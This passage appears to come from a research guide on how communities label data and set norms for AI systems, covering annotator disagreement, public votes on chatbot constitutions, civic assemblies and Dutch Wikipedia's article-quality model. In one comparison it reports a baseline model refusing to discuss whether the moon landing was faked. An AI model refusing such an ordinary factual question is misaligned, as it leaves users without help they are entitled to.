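Counting also gives shy annotators as much weight as forceful ones. One Wikibench participant worried that less established editors would follow the prominent ones, and a secret vote removes most of that pressure. But Fleisig and colleagues point out that equal weight ignores differences in how much people know about an item and how much the system's decisions affect them. For example, a count gives someone who may lose their account the same weight as a paid worker who will never visit the forum.

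The jury theorem requires annotators to judge independently, and discussion tends to destroy that independence. If four of the five annotators defer to whoever speaks first, their unanimous answer is only as reliable as that one person's, 60% in the earlier example, yet it looks much more certain than a three-to-two vote. But discussion can also spread knowledge that only one person had, as the note about the coffee logo did in Wikibench. For the five annotators, discussion improves on majority voting only if it makes the group's answer right more than 68% of the time, the accuracy they would get from a vote. Experiments have found that discussion sometimes helps and sometimes doesn't. Collecting everyone's label before anyone speaks takes little effort and preserves a record of their independent judgements.

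### Keeping the disagreement

Perspectivists question whether a group needs a single answer. They treat variation in labels as information about people, whereas the older practice treats it as noise to average away. In support, Fleisig and colleagues cite findings that annotators' backgrounds and experiences affect their labels, and that majority labels match the judgements of white annotators disproportionately often. They also note that annotators have disagreed even on tasks that seem purely factual, such as deciding whether a picture of a bird counts as a "bird".

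A model trained only on majority labels can't learn how divided the annotators were. An example is labelled "violation" whether the vote was twenty to nothing or eleven to nine, so the model may become equally confident about both. Training on the distribution of labels preserves the difference, and developers who keep every label can also model individual annotators and predict who would object.

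Keeping every label makes careless ones harder to deal with, because an annotator who clicks at random also adds to the spread of labels. If developers throw out anyone who often disagrees with the rest, they bring back majority rule. One remedy is to mix in a few items on which no reasonable person would disagree and drop the annotators who get those wrong.

The larger difficulty comes when the system has to act. If 60% of members call a comment a violation, the forum must still either remove it or leave it up, and the label distribution doesn't determine the threshold for removal. Fleisig and colleagues note that most perspectivist papers still test their models against majority labels. They attribute this to the same problem, since a model usually gives one output and researchers have few other ways to judge whether it was good.

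A compromise is to keep several answers, but not all of them. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, sort people into groups with similar priorities and learn one set of priorities for each group. The researchers want each group's priorities to predict its members' choices well, which favours many groups, but they also want even the two most similar groups to differ clearly, which favours few.

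They tested the method on choices between train journeys, which suit it because an app can recommend the cheap train to one passenger and the fast one to another. A forum can't do this with a comment, which it must either remove or leave up for everyone. The method also assumes that people broadly agree on what each value means and differ only in how much weight they give it. That assumption would not have held for the Wikipedia editors who argued over what "damaging" meant.

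### Public votes on rules for chatbots

Chatbot companies have tried combining these approaches on a larger scale. They usually ask the public about general rules or sample answers, and far too many people are affected for everyone to join one conversation.

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes a project by Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation. Anthropic trains its models partly on a "constitution", a written list of principles. The two organisations asked 1,002 American adults to help write a new one. The sample was representative by age, gender, income and region, but the researchers excluded people who had never read about or discussed generative AI.

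Participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and suggestions that a constitution couldn't implement, leaving 275 statements.

The researchers chose statements for the constitution by their support across opinion groups rather than their overall popularity. Software sorted the participants into two groups based on their votes, and the researchers scored each statement by multiplying the share of one group that agreed by the share of the other. If 95% of a large group and 50% of a small one agree with a statement, it scores 0.95 × 0.50, or 0.475, even if the first group is so large that 86% of all participants agree. That is below the cut-off of 0.723, which the researchers set by taking the highest-scoring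 statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's existing constitution.

This formula stops a large group from outvoting a small one, but it also lets a small group block what most people want. The news site Democracy Technologies reports that 56% of participants agreed that "the AI should prioritize the needs of marginalized communities" and 25% disagreed. The statement was left out. Some of those who disagreed may have opposed the aim, while others may have objected only to the word "prioritize". They could have explained their objections in a discussion.

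Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The model with the public's constitution showed less bias on all nine social dimensions of a standard test, including disability, and did about as well as the other in language and mathematics. Human raters found little difference in how helpful or harmless the two were. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained the evidence that it was real, while the other refused to answer.

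The public's input clearly changed the model, but it is harder to say whether the model did what the public wanted, because the researchers had no direct measure of whether it followed its principles. On a test based on opinion surveys, its answers were slightly less similar to Americans' answers than the other model's were, by two to three percentage points for every political group. Huang and colleagues think this is because the model more often declined to give an opinion, which may be what people who asked for impartiality wanted.

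Participants could read and vote on each other's statements but not reply to them, so hardly any discussion took place. Huang and colleagues suggest adding deliberation in future. Only the researchers talked through their differences, when deciding which statements meant the same thing. The model remained an experiment, though Anthropic later added a principle about disability rights from the project to the constitution for Claude 3, released in March 2024.

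OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a similar exercise based on examples. About 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States, each reviewed 5 to 20 requests to a chatbot. For each request, they ranked four possible answers and explained their ranking. A reasoning model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, and people agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. This agreement is weaker support for the Model Spec than it sounds because, as OpenAI acknowledges, earlier training on human preferences had probably influenced how the reasoning model interpreted the document.

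OpenAI turned the main disagreements into proposed changes. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a software vendor's summary, the company clarified that its models may write political content for a broad audience. It did not adopt two other changes that participants favoured. It thought allowing more political content tailored to particular people was too risky at scale, and it put off allowing erotica for consenting adults pending more research. OpenAI reported changes to the Model Spec but did not measure how they affected a model's behaviour.

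As in Anthropic's project, the participants worked alone and the deliberation took place inside the company. OpenAI's reviewers weighed risks that someone ranking four answers would have had little reason to consider, such as mass political manipulation. They may have been right to do so, but the participants never got to hear or answer their arguments. OpenAI also didn't ask the participants whether the final proposals reflected what they had meant.

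A successor, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, January 2026), makes more use of people's reasons. It includes criteria that participants in the same study rated from −10 to 10, some of which they had written themselves. One request asked about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. Some participants wanted an answer without moral or religious commentary, while another wanted it to explain the Islamic context. The full dataset keeps both criteria, but a shorter version, with at most four highly rated and compatible criteria per request, contains neither.

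In a follow-up with 982 people, people preferred the answer that scored higher on the criteria a little over 60% of the time, whichever version of the list the researchers used. So the criteria capture part of what people care about, and shortening the list reduced accuracy only slightly. But although the dataset records participants' reasons, participants never saw the criteria others had written, so they had no chance to be persuaded by them.

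In March 2026 OpenAI wrote that it was still investing in collective alignment, while Anthropic has moved towards conversation. Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI*, published in May 2026, describes dialogues with scholars, clergy and others from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. These dialogues may influence Claude's constitution, and people who attended meetings in late March told Scientific American that the aim was to help refine it. The participants could argue with the company and each other, but they were not a representative sample and Anthropic mentions no vote.

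Representative samples can be combined with discussion. Democracy Technologies notes that Meta held a forum on generative AI in October 2023 with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which is known for polls that survey a sample of the public before and after participants discuss an issue in small groups.

### Matching the method to the item

The best choice depends mainly on why people disagree and whether the system can treat people differently:

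| Kind of item | Suitable method | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| A checkable fact, where most errors are slips | Several independent labels and a majority or weighted vote | A misreading that most annotators share |
| A case that depends on knowledge few members have | Discussion, or written notes that everyone reads | Others defer to someone who only sounds expert |
| A rule with several conditions | Labels for each condition and for the verdict, with discussion where they conflict | Nobody has decided which vote prevails |
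| A confident split over what a norm requires | Discussion of the rule as well as the item, with dissent on record | The group agrees on words and still applies them differently |
| A matter of taste, where each user can have their own setting | The label distribution, or separate settings | Careless labels pass for real preferences |
| A general rule for millions of users | A representative vote, ideally after a smaller sample has discussed the options | The organisers choose the wording and the cut-off |

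A group often can't tell in advance which kind of item it has. Getting two independent labels for each item is an easy way to find out. If two annotators are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, they will disagree on about 18 of every 100 items and both be wrong on about one. The group can then spend its discussion time on the 18. It should also discuss a few randomly chosen items on which the two agreed, because errors that both annotators make won't show up as disagreements.

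## Deciding who takes part

The choice of participants can determine the answer a panel reaches, because discussion can't correct a mistake that everyone taking part shares. Suppose 60 of a forum's 100 members recognise a phrase as a friendly greeting and the other 40 take it for an insult. If organisers draw five members at random, the five will almost always include someone who can explain the greeting to the others. If they draw all five from the 40, the panel will call the phrase an insult however carefully its members discuss it, because none of them knows it is a greeting.

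### Labels from outsiders

The best-known evidence concerns African American English. In 2019, Maarten Sap and colleagues examined several widely used sets of labelled tweets and found that tweets with features of the dialect were more likely to be labelled "toxic". Models trained on these labels were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in the dialect. In an experiment, the researchers told some annotators which dialect a tweet was in, and those annotators labelled fewer tweets offensive. Part of the problem was therefore missing information, which a project can supply without replacing its annotators.

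Local knowledge is hard to put into labelling guidelines. In 2019, Desmond Patton and colleagues asked graduate students and Chicago community members to label about 1,850 tweets with images from a study of gang violence, and the two groups' labels differed. The difference doesn't by itself show who was right, but someone from the neighbourhood may know that an apparent threat is a song lyric or that a name belongs to a friend who died, and guidelines can't list every song and name.

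More recent research suggests that a panel of outsiders may remove a group's harmless posts while leaving up attacks on it. Munir and colleagues report that annotators are more likely to flag hate speech when it targets their own racial group. Changing the number of votes needed for removal would reduce one type of error but increase the other. For images, *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* cites a finding by Hall and colleagues that annotators from outside a region are more likely than locals to accept exaggerated or stereotypical depictions of it as representative.

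### Four ways to find participants

A project that wants community members still has to decide which ones to ask. Four common methods have different strengths:

| Method | Good for | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Open volunteering | Finding motivated people who know the rules well | The most active members end up speaking for everyone |
| Recruitment through local organisations | Learning about needs that staff have seen in many cases | Staff see those needs through their own projects |
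| Inviting groups that developers usually leave out | Hearing concerns that a majority would overlook or outvote | A dozen people have to stand for millions |
| Random selection | Getting a cross-section for rules that apply to everyone | Most people decline, and small groups may be missing |

### Volunteers from an online community

Wikibench relied on volunteers, most of whom already patrolled Wikipedia every day. Zent, Khadar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Online Communities as Collaborative Testbeds for Collective Alignment* that researchers should do much more of their work with online communities like Wikipedia's. Members care how the system turns out and know the setting, so they can explain what a model got wrong. Their rules and wikis are a dated record of how their standards have changed. Communities of hundreds to hundreds of thousands of people are also large enough to contain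 real disagreements, and many already have ways to settle them. ChatGPT's users as a whole wouldn't count as such a community, since they share a product but not an identity or a set of norms.

The argument rests partly on invented examples. In one, members of a mental health forum can't agree on which topics are harmful, but they agree to put a warning on posts about past struggles and to remove posts that encourage harm now. A survey that asked whether to allow each topic would probably have missed this compromise. The example shows what discussion among members could achieve, but not how often real forums reach such compromises.

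Zent and colleagues acknowledge that discussion may amplify organisers and frequent contributors, while "lurkers", who read but rarely post, stay silent. This matters for moderation because what an AI system removes or leaves up also affects what lurkers see. A short private questionnaire might reach some of them, but some Reddit forums have banned surveys after too many requests from researchers.

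Researchers have also abused their access. In 2025, members of r/changemyview, a Reddit forum for debating opinions, learned that researchers had posted AI-generated comments there without permission. The forum now publishes guidelines for research. Zent and colleagues think a real partnership has to give communities the power to decline, and they asked the forum's moderators to review their plans before writing about the forum.

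### Local organisations and a health test in India

Samiksha, the Indian project to test healthcare chatbots, started by consulting organisations instead of issuing a public call. In 2025 the researchers interviewed representatives of five health organisations, four of which had already launched chatbots, about what people ask and what a useful answer looks like. From these interviews, the researchers drew up eight topics, such as maternal health and the care of older people, plus a category for everything else.

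Fifteen paid workers then wrote 810 questions, divided equally between Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. One asked whether eating papaya leaves helps with dengue fever. Another asked what to do when older women in the family say to breastfeed immediately after birth but hospital doctors prevent it. A medical exam translated from English would be unlikely to include either. But the researchers' examples influenced some of the questions. After they gave one about snakebites, several workers wrote about rat bites.

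Three models answered every question. A group of 23 workers, 12 of whom had also written questions, rated the answers for clarity, helpfulness, apparent accuracy and completeness. They also compared answers in pairs and recorded spoken explanations. The researchers did not write reference answers, because many of the questions had no single correct answer. Overall, the workers liked the answers from Qwen3, a Chinese model, most, followed by those from Sarvam-M, an Indian model, and then Meta's Llama 3.1.

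The researchers also had two AI models judge the same answers. Both gave nearly every answer close to full marks. Their scores correlated at about 0.40 with each other but only about 0.13 with the workers' scores, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. One of the AI judges, GPT-4o, preferred Sarvam-M to Qwen3, so relying on it alone would have changed the winner. The workers may still have been wrong about the medicine. They said accuracy was hard to assess, and the researchers recommend a separate check by experts.

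The organisations decided much of what the test covered, but the researchers decided what to leave out. The organisations wanted chatbots to ask for missing details and to take a person's family and culture into account. The test allowed only one reply to each question, so a chatbot could not follow up, and none of the four criteria was specifically about culture. One organisation favoured reassuring, even slightly optimistic answers, while another wanted complete facts with references. The researchers covered both views with broad criteria instead of asking the organisations to resolve the disagreement together.

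The workers who wrote the questions were aged 19 to 36, and all but one had studied beyond high school. They could ask about caring for an elderly parent, but the parent might have had different questions. The organisations' representatives acknowledged a similar limit, telling the researchers that their own observations could not replace input from users.

### Groups that developers usually leave out

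Bergman, Marchal and colleagues (2024), in *STELA*, deliberately recruited people whom AI developers rarely consult. The Google DeepMind researchers held eight video discussions with 44 people in the United States. They held two sessions each for women, Latino participants, African Americans and Southeast Asians, with different people in each session.

To prepare, the researchers asked experts on online abuse to list themes relevant to each group. They had one chatbot try to provoke another into inappropriate answers on those themes, and chose borderline conversations from the results. Participants rated each conversation on a seven-point scale from "not appropriate" to "fully appropriate". They then discussed it with a moderator in a 90-minute session and rated it again anonymously. In each group's first session, participants could also suggest missing themes, which the researchers used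 to prepare the second.

Two of the researchers turned the participants' comments into 38 rules. For instance, when a participant complained that an answer seemed "judgmental and mean", the researchers wrote a rule against being rude or judgemental. They compared the list with published rules for the AI models Anthropic's Claude, DeepMind's Sparrow and Meta's Llama 2.

Ten of the 38 rules called for impartiality, compared with one of Sparrow's 23 rules and none of Claude's or Llama 2's. Participants also put more emphasis on citing sources, explaining context and admitting uncertainty. In one conversation, a chatbot told a user from rural Southeast Asia that five years of work as a software engineer ruled out a scholarship. A participant said the chatbot should have admitted that it couldn't tell and directed the user to someone who could. In another, a chatbot blamed the shortage of African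 Americans in technology on unequal access to computers and the internet. A participant called this explanation only "partly correct" because it ignored the worse services that states provide to Black schools.

Developers' rules focused more on preventing harm, which was the subject of all 11 of Llama 2's rules but only five of STELA's. This doesn't show that STELA's participants cared less about harm, because the researchers had left out the most toxic conversations, and people discussing a borderline remark about scholarships had no reason to propose a ban on weapons advice. The study also had no comparison group, so it is unclear whether the wish for impartiality was particular to these participants. Some people in Anthropic's representative American sample asked for it too.

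The list of rules is better evidence of what developers had overlooked than of what any community had agreed on. Bergman and colleagues did not ask participants to reach a consensus, and they kept a rule even if only one of the two researchers had noticed it. A single person's comment could therefore become a rule for the whole group. The participants in each session shared a background but had no common forum or rulebook. Some rules, such as avoiding harmful stereotypes and supporting factual claims with sources, have stronger support because they came up in all four groups.

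### A random draw in Snohomish County

In spring 2026, Snohomish County, north of Seattle, held a civic assembly on how its government should use AI. In a civic assembly, randomly chosen residents study an issue and recommend what to do. The National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI* explains that the organiser, Civic Genius, sent 15,000 letters to random addresses and used software to draw a representative group. According to New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*, 40 residents met over three weekends and approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations.

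KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026) describes a group that included a software engineer who used AI every day and a school behavioural specialist who was "very against AI". Participants questioned experts, studied a list of AI tools the county already used, and acted out scenes such as reporting a heart attack to an unhelpful AI operator. They wrote proposals, posted them on the walls for comments, and voted anonymously on their phones. A recommendation needed 80% support to pass. Those that passed included telling residents when staff use AI to answer their emails and leaving final decisions to humans.

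Some debates were about how to judge an AI system. One group proposed that the county stop using any system with an error rate above 15%, while others wanted a limit closer to 5%. Participants could vote on a number, but they would also have needed to agree on what counts as an error.

The random draw brought in people who would not normally attend a public meeting. A facilitator who used to collect residents' views for a nearby city told KNKX that older, retired homeowners often dominate such meetings. But the draw could choose only from people who answered the letter and could spare three weekends. Organisers can correct for age or neighbourhood more easily than for an interest in politics or strong feelings about AI.

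KNKX counted 29 participants, not 40, and the result of one vote suggests that 29 were there at the end. A proposal to use AI as a tool for employees, without replacing whole departments, failed with 79% of the vote. That matches 23 votes out of 29, one short of the threshold, whereas no whole number of votes out of 40 rounds to 79%. The organisers may have planned for 40 people, or 40 may have started and 11 dropped out. If 11 dropped out, the assembly lost more than a quarter of its members, and it also became less representative if those who left had the least free time.

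Random selection also left the organisers in control of the agenda. Some participants wanted more time to discuss the environmental impact of data centres, but the facilitators steered them back to the county's own use of AI. A few wrote environmental recommendations in their spare time, and the facilitators eventually agreed to add these as an appendix to the final report.

### What a written profile can stand in for

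Lin and Wei (2026) recruited no community members for *CommunityBench*, which tests whether AI models can predict the preferences of 6,919 Reddit communities. GPT-4o summarised each community's values from its 50 most upvoted posts and its style of conversation from the top comments in a thread. A model receives this profile, a post and about four comments, and must choose the comment the community liked best. The best of 17 models was right 40% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing. Models did worse on smaller communities.

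In another task, models write replies in a community's style, and three AI judges decide which of two replies better fits the community's profile. To check the judges, Lin and Wei paid three people to make the same comparisons and told them to rely only on the profile. The majority verdict of the AI judges matched the human label for 97% of wins and 90% of ties. This is good evidence that people and AI models read a profile the same way, but both will be wrong if the profile misdescribes the community.

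A profile can stand in for members in judging whether a reply sounds like the forum or repeats its popular opinions. It is less useful for deciding whether a comment breaks a rule, because the answer may depend on an exception that no popular post mentions. Summaries also lose useful detail. Lin and Wei found that models predicted preferences better from the original conversations than from summaries.

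The votes used to determine the "correct" answers record preferences rather than norms. Reddit also publishes only a comment's net score, so 100 upvotes and 95 downvotes look the same as five upvotes and none. Lin and Wei estimate each comment's upvotes and downvotes from the share of upvotes on the whole post. If 95% of the votes on the post were upvotes, a simple version of this calculation would give the comment with 100 upvotes and 95 downvotes about five upvotes and almost no downvotes. The data would then leave out most of the people who voted on it, including nearly all its opponents.

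Zent and colleagues also suggest consulting documents before people, but they mean the rules and guides that a community maintains itself. Members can often challenge these, whereas CommunityBench's communities had no part in writing or checking their profiles. Showing each profile to a few members and asking what it gets wrong would be a simple improvement. AI delegates that speak for absent members would need a similar check.

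### Subgroups and people outside the group

Even a random draw can miss a small group. If a group makes up 2% of the population, a random draw of 40 people has about a 45% chance of including none of its members (0.98⁴⁰ ≈ 0.45). The National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly* notes that the county includes three federally recognised Native American tribes, and a simple draw could easily leave out any of them. Organisers can avoid this by reserving seats.

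The number of seats to reserve for a subgroup depends on whether participants will discuss or vote. A discussion needs at least a few people who can explain how a rule affects the subgroup, while a vote needs seats in proportion to the subgroup's share of the community. Suppose blind people make up 5% of a forum and organisers give them five of 20 seats to discuss image descriptions. The discussion will probably improve, but a simple vote would give blind members 25% of the votes, five times their share of the forum. The organisers can give each blind member's vote less weight, or publish the two groups' labels separately so that everyone can see where they differ.

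Members of a subgroup can still disagree when seats are reserved for them. In STELA, women discussing the pay gap objected to an answer that overlooked women who can't have children or choose not to. Samiksha's organisations reported that community health workers tended to prefer concise answers, while patients and carers wanted longer and more reassuring ones. A single representative of "women" or "health chatbot users" could easily have missed these differences.

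Some people affected by a system don't belong to the community. Wikipedia's patrollers judge edits by newcomers who may never make another. Snohomish County uses cameras that read number plates, including those of drivers who live elsewhere. County employees would have to follow the assembly's rules, but the county executive kept them out of the assembly to protect its independence. Several participants complained that they couldn't question the staff. Employees could have explained their work and answered questions without having a vote.

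Outsiders can also submit examples or comment on draft labels, while members still decide what their own norm is. This does not settle whether an outsider's objection should ever override that norm.

### Payment and influence

Payment affects who can afford to take part. STELA paid $75 an hour. Snohomish County's participants received $500 and childcare. Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government* reports roughly 40 hours of work, so the $500 comes to about $12.50 an hour, less than Washington's minimum wage. Samiksha paid its workers 10 rupees for each question and 20 for each evaluation. It paid the five organisations nothing, which favours those with staff to spare. The researchers plan to compensate organisations in future.

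Payment can also discourage honest disagreement. Munir and colleagues describe workers who give the answers they think the client wants because they fear losing pay. Samiksha's workers became more willing to criticise the chatbots once they understood that nobody was testing them. Paying workers for their time, with no penalty for unusual labels, should make it easier for them to disagree.

Zent and colleagues also warn against "participation washing", or consulting people mainly to look inclusive. This can happen even when researchers mean well, because a company may replace the model before anyone acts on what participants said. Bergman and colleagues, for example, did not test whether STELA's rules made a chatbot less harmful.

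Participants in Snohomish County's civic assembly on AI learned during the first weekend how many AI tools the county already used, and one asked, "Why are we here?" The council had passed a resolution supporting the assembly, and council members told KNKX that they would consider turning its recommendations into law. *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly’s work on AI* (Richmond, 2026) reported the council's recognition in July, but that recognition does not commit the county to any of the 35 recommendations.

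Before recruiting anyone, organisers can reduce the risk of a consultation that has no influence by stating which decisions are still open and who will make them. They can also promise a written answer to each recommendation by a fixed date. For a forum testing a moderation tool, the most important commitment would be to leave the tool switched off if members decide it fails their test.

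## Writing and revising what the label means

Once a group has chosen its participants, they need to agree on what the label means. Suppose the cycling forum defines advertising as "promoting a product or service". A member who owns a repair shop answers a question about squeaking brakes and adds that the shop can fix them. Whoever wrote the definition was probably thinking of strangers who post discount codes. If two members label the reply differently and both quote the definition, the group has to decide what it wants the rule to cover.

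### Why a definition rarely covers every case

People often discover their standards by applying them. The developers in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) set criteria for grading an AI model's answers and kept changing them as they graded. Researchers call this "criteria drift". Teachers similarly update a marking scheme after seeing which mistakes their students make. Criteria can also come to depend on one model's answers, so a group may need to rethink them when a developer replaces the model.

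A scale is harder to define than a yes-or-no label because every pair of neighbouring levels needs a boundary. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026), which presents a tool for scoring text with AI, recommends comparing items with the same score to see what they have in common, and items with different scores to see what separates them.

A community that borrows another's scale still has to work out what the labels mean. When Wikimedia's developers described ORES, English Wikipedia had seven levels of article quality, Italian Wikipedia had five and Tamil Wikipedia had three. Even wikis with the same scale can differ on what each level means, and the meaning can change over time.

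### A quality scale for Dutch Wikipedia

Editors on Dutch Wikipedia had discussed a scale for article quality since 2004. They voted down one proposal in 2006, and a working group set up the next year "never got far", one editor recalled in *Build article quality model for Dutch Wikipedia* (Halfak, 2019), a request on Wikimedia Phabricator. The editors had a tag for the most basic articles (*beginnetje*, or "little beginning") and one for showcase articles (*etalage*, or "shop window"), but none for those in between.

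At a Wikimedia event in May 2019, Dutch editors asked Aaron Halfaker about a model that could rate articles, like the one on English Wikipedia. Developers normally train such a model to follow a rating scale that editors already use. The Dutch editors had no complete scale and were reluctant to adopt the English one, partly because the two communities have different guidelines for writing articles. *Collective Meaning Cascades but Strange Ducks Swim Upstream* (Halfaker, Kuo and colleagues, 2025) describes how they developed a scale and a model together.

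In May 2020 Ciell Brusse, a Dutch Wikipedia administrator and co-author of the paper, proposed the project in the community's main discussion space. Some editors doubted that AI could judge quality, and others feared losing control of their articles to it. The community agreed to an experiment in which only editors who opted in would see the model's ratings.

The developers and their Dutch collaborators began with a rough scale that reused whatever the community already had:

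| Class | First definition |
|---|---|
| A | Articles with the *etalage* tag |
| B | Articles that had lost the *etalage* tag, plus a list of "rough diamonds" compiled by the community |
| C | Articles between B and D, with 3,000 to 5,000 bytes of text |
| D | Articles that had lost the *beginnetje* tag |
| E | Articles with the *beginnetje* tag |

Everyone involved knew this was too simple. They hoped editors who had never agreed on a definition could still say what was wrong with a particular rating.

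The developers trained a first model on this scale and used it to rate every article on Dutch Wikipedia. They then posted 100 of the ratings on a wiki page for comment. They drew 20 articles at random from each predicted class, because most articles are of low quality and a simple random sample would have contained few good ones. One editor wanted to lower an article from C to D because it relied on a single report, but asked whether "strictly speaking" it met the criteria for C. The model had applied the length rule correctly, and the editor was objecting to the rule. After the audit, the editors wrote a second version of the scale that, among other changes, required a C article to have an infobox (the panel of key facts beside the text) and a D article to have at least one source.

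The new definitions required new labels for the middle classes. The developers picked 100 articles that the second model had rated B, C or D, and had three editors label each one in Wikilabels. The three disagreed on 56 of the 100. Editors can disagree this often even if each is usually right. If each has a 76% chance of choosing the right class and their errors are independent, all three will be right only 44% of the time (0.76³ ≈ 0.44). So some of the 56 disagreements may have been ordinary slips. The sample also left out the classes that were easiest to recognise.

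Others came from the rule that every article above E needs a source. When Brusse asked the labellers about it, several said they had applied it very strictly. The writers of some older articles had named their source only in an edit comment, so an article that seemed good could end up in E. One editor defended the rule as a good reflection of quality, while others wanted to relax it. The group moved the requirement up to C and accepted a general source listed under a heading such as "literature" or "external link". They then used the revised scale to settle the disputed labels.

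The developers trained the third model on 160 articles, 32 from each class. It chose the right class 80.8% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing, and they released it to their Dutch collaborators for testing. Halfaker and colleagues don't give separate results for each class or the number of articles used to measure accuracy. The 80.8% includes results for A and E, which the community had defined years earlier. If the articles were split equally among the classes and the model got every A and E right, its accuracy on the three classes the project had to define was about 68%.

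Brusse thinks the project got further than earlier attempts because participants focused on whether the scale was useful rather than whether it was correct. The lower stakes may also have helped. In 2006 the whole community was voting on a scale, whereas this one came from a small group of interested editors and supported an optional tool. The editors showed that working through cases can produce a definition, but not that Dutch Wikipedia would now vote for it.

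### Three responses to a surprising rating

Editors who turned the tool on saw the model's ratings under article titles, next to links, and in edit histories. Brusse set up a page, named after a Dutch expression about strange ducks, where they could report ratings that seemed wrong or odd. Each week she discussed the reports in Dutch with editors and took a summary to the developers.

Halfaker and colleagues turn this practice into a procedure for checking whether the guideline supports the model's rating and whether the guideline itself is right. If the guideline is right but the model departed from it, the developers fix the model. If the guideline is wrong, the community changes it and the developers update the model to match. If the guideline is right and the model followed it, the person who was surprised has misunderstood the guideline.

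In the first audit, the model rated a list of players for the football club Middlesbrough. The scale was meant for articles, not lists, so it didn't need to change. Instead, the developers improved how they selected pages. For missing infoboxes, the developers had to improve how the model detected them, and the editors also had to add them to the scale.

The source requirement was a fault in the guideline. Editors who applied it as written gave low ratings to articles they thought were good, and a model that followed it perfectly would have given those articles low ratings too.

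The third response arose when the model rated an article D. One editor objected that the article's two sources were inaccessible and uninformative, and placed it "at the bottom of E". Another editor replied that E was only for real *beginnetje* articles, so a poor article that had outgrown that stage did not belong there. On this view, the model and the guideline were both right, and the first editor needed to better understand what E meant.

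But the reply also left room to extend E to poor articles if the group agreed and could find a "(measurable) way" to do it. The first editor may have understood E and wanted a different rule. A group that treats every such objection as a misunderstanding won't learn when its rule is wrong, and experienced members could use the third response to dismiss newcomers. One safeguard is to explain the rule and then ask whether the person still thinks the result is wrong.

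The procedure also treats a bad guideline as a sign that the rating is bad. But a model that learns from examples can break a bad rule and still give the right rating. For example, it would have been right if it had rated an unsourced article D while the rule still required D-class articles to have a source. In that case, the group should change the rule and leave the model as it is.

### Does the norm follow the model?

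AI alignment usually means adjusting a model until it follows a standard that people already have. Halfaker and colleagues argue that the model also influences the standard. In their account, a model and a written policy are both imperfect translations of what a community means, and people often notice the errors in either one only when they apply it. They advise developers to let the community revise its norms and the model together rather than treat existing documents as a fixed target.

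The Dutch project supports a modest version of this claim. The scale and the model changed in turn, and the ratings prompted comments that years of general discussion had not turned into a scale. But the model played only a small part in the best-documented change. Editors moved the source requirement because they disagreed with each other's labels, and the model had only helped select the articles. A list of articles without ratings might have started the same argument. The study had no group that worked without a model, so it can't separate the effect of the AI from that of discussing real cases.

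More worryingly, members may adapt their norm to what the model can do. The editor who asked for a measurable way to identify poor articles was already taking the software's limits into account. A program can check for an infobox or a source more easily than it can detect clumsy writing. Editors may also have preferred simple criteria for their own convenience. But if a community stops caring about clumsy writing because its model can't recognise it, the model's score will rise even though the model hasn't improved.

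In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), 410 crowd workers gave more than 7,000 labels, some after seeing an AI model's suggestions. The suggestions moved their labels towards the model's and made the workers more confident, but didn't make them faster. Measuring a model against these labels raised its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both false alarms and misses, by as much as 0.56 for some labels. Crowd workers labelling alone may be easier to sway than community members who discuss their reasons, though discussion could also spread the model's influence to people who had resisted it.

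Even when members agree on a revised standard, they may have adapted it to the examples they saw. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) asks whether people who revised their criteria after seeing a model's outputs had refined them or were reacting to those outputs. People who see the same striking examples tend to change their minds in the same direction, so they may agree on a standard that suits only those examples.

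A group could test whether its members are adapting to the model by having some of them label items without ever seeing the model's ratings. It could also split its members into two subgroups and show each a model that makes different mistakes. If both subgroups arrive at similar definitions, those probably reflect something the members share, but if each subgroup moves towards its own model, the members are probably adapting.

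Old ratings also help with this. Suppose a model matches 70 of 100 labels, then matches 80 after members revise their definition and relabel the same items. If nobody has retrained the model, the whole gain comes from the changed labels. Members can then check whether their reasons for each change would still hold if the model didn't exist. The Dutch editors' reason for moving the source requirement passes this test, because it concerned how people used to cite sources. Halfaker and colleagues report no comparison with labels from editors who had not seen the ratings, so the influence of the other ratings is unknown.

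### Definitions that annotators help to write

Researchers used disagreement to improve definitions before chatbots were common. *Revolt* (Chang, Amershi and Kamar, 2017) let crowd workers label items without detailed guidelines. When workers disagreed, they explained their labels and then sorted the disputed items into categories. The person who requested the data could then decide how to label each category. For example, someone collecting web pages about cars might find a category for car insurance and include or exclude all of it without paying for new labels. The method cost more at the start than ordinary labelling. In a community, the members could make the final decision about each category.

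In *Annotator in the Loop*, Schmer-Galunder, Wheelock and colleagues (2024) worked with the same seven American annotators for ten weeks. The annotators labelled almost 12,000 comments from news sites for reasoning, curiosity, respect, compassion, alienation and moral outrage. During three training sessions, they labelled examples separately, discussed their differences and helped the researchers revise the definitions of these six qualities. The researchers then stopped changing the definitions but held weekly meetings about difficult comments.

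The annotators were still finding new problems with the definitions weeks later. One wrote that annotators had to devise "more specific attribute definitions" as the project went on. The annotators came to share a more detailed understanding of the definitions, but the written versions stayed the same, so anyone who uses the dataset can read the official definition of "respect" but not all the distinctions the annotators made when applying it. Recording each decision with the comment that prompted it would have preserved those distinctions.

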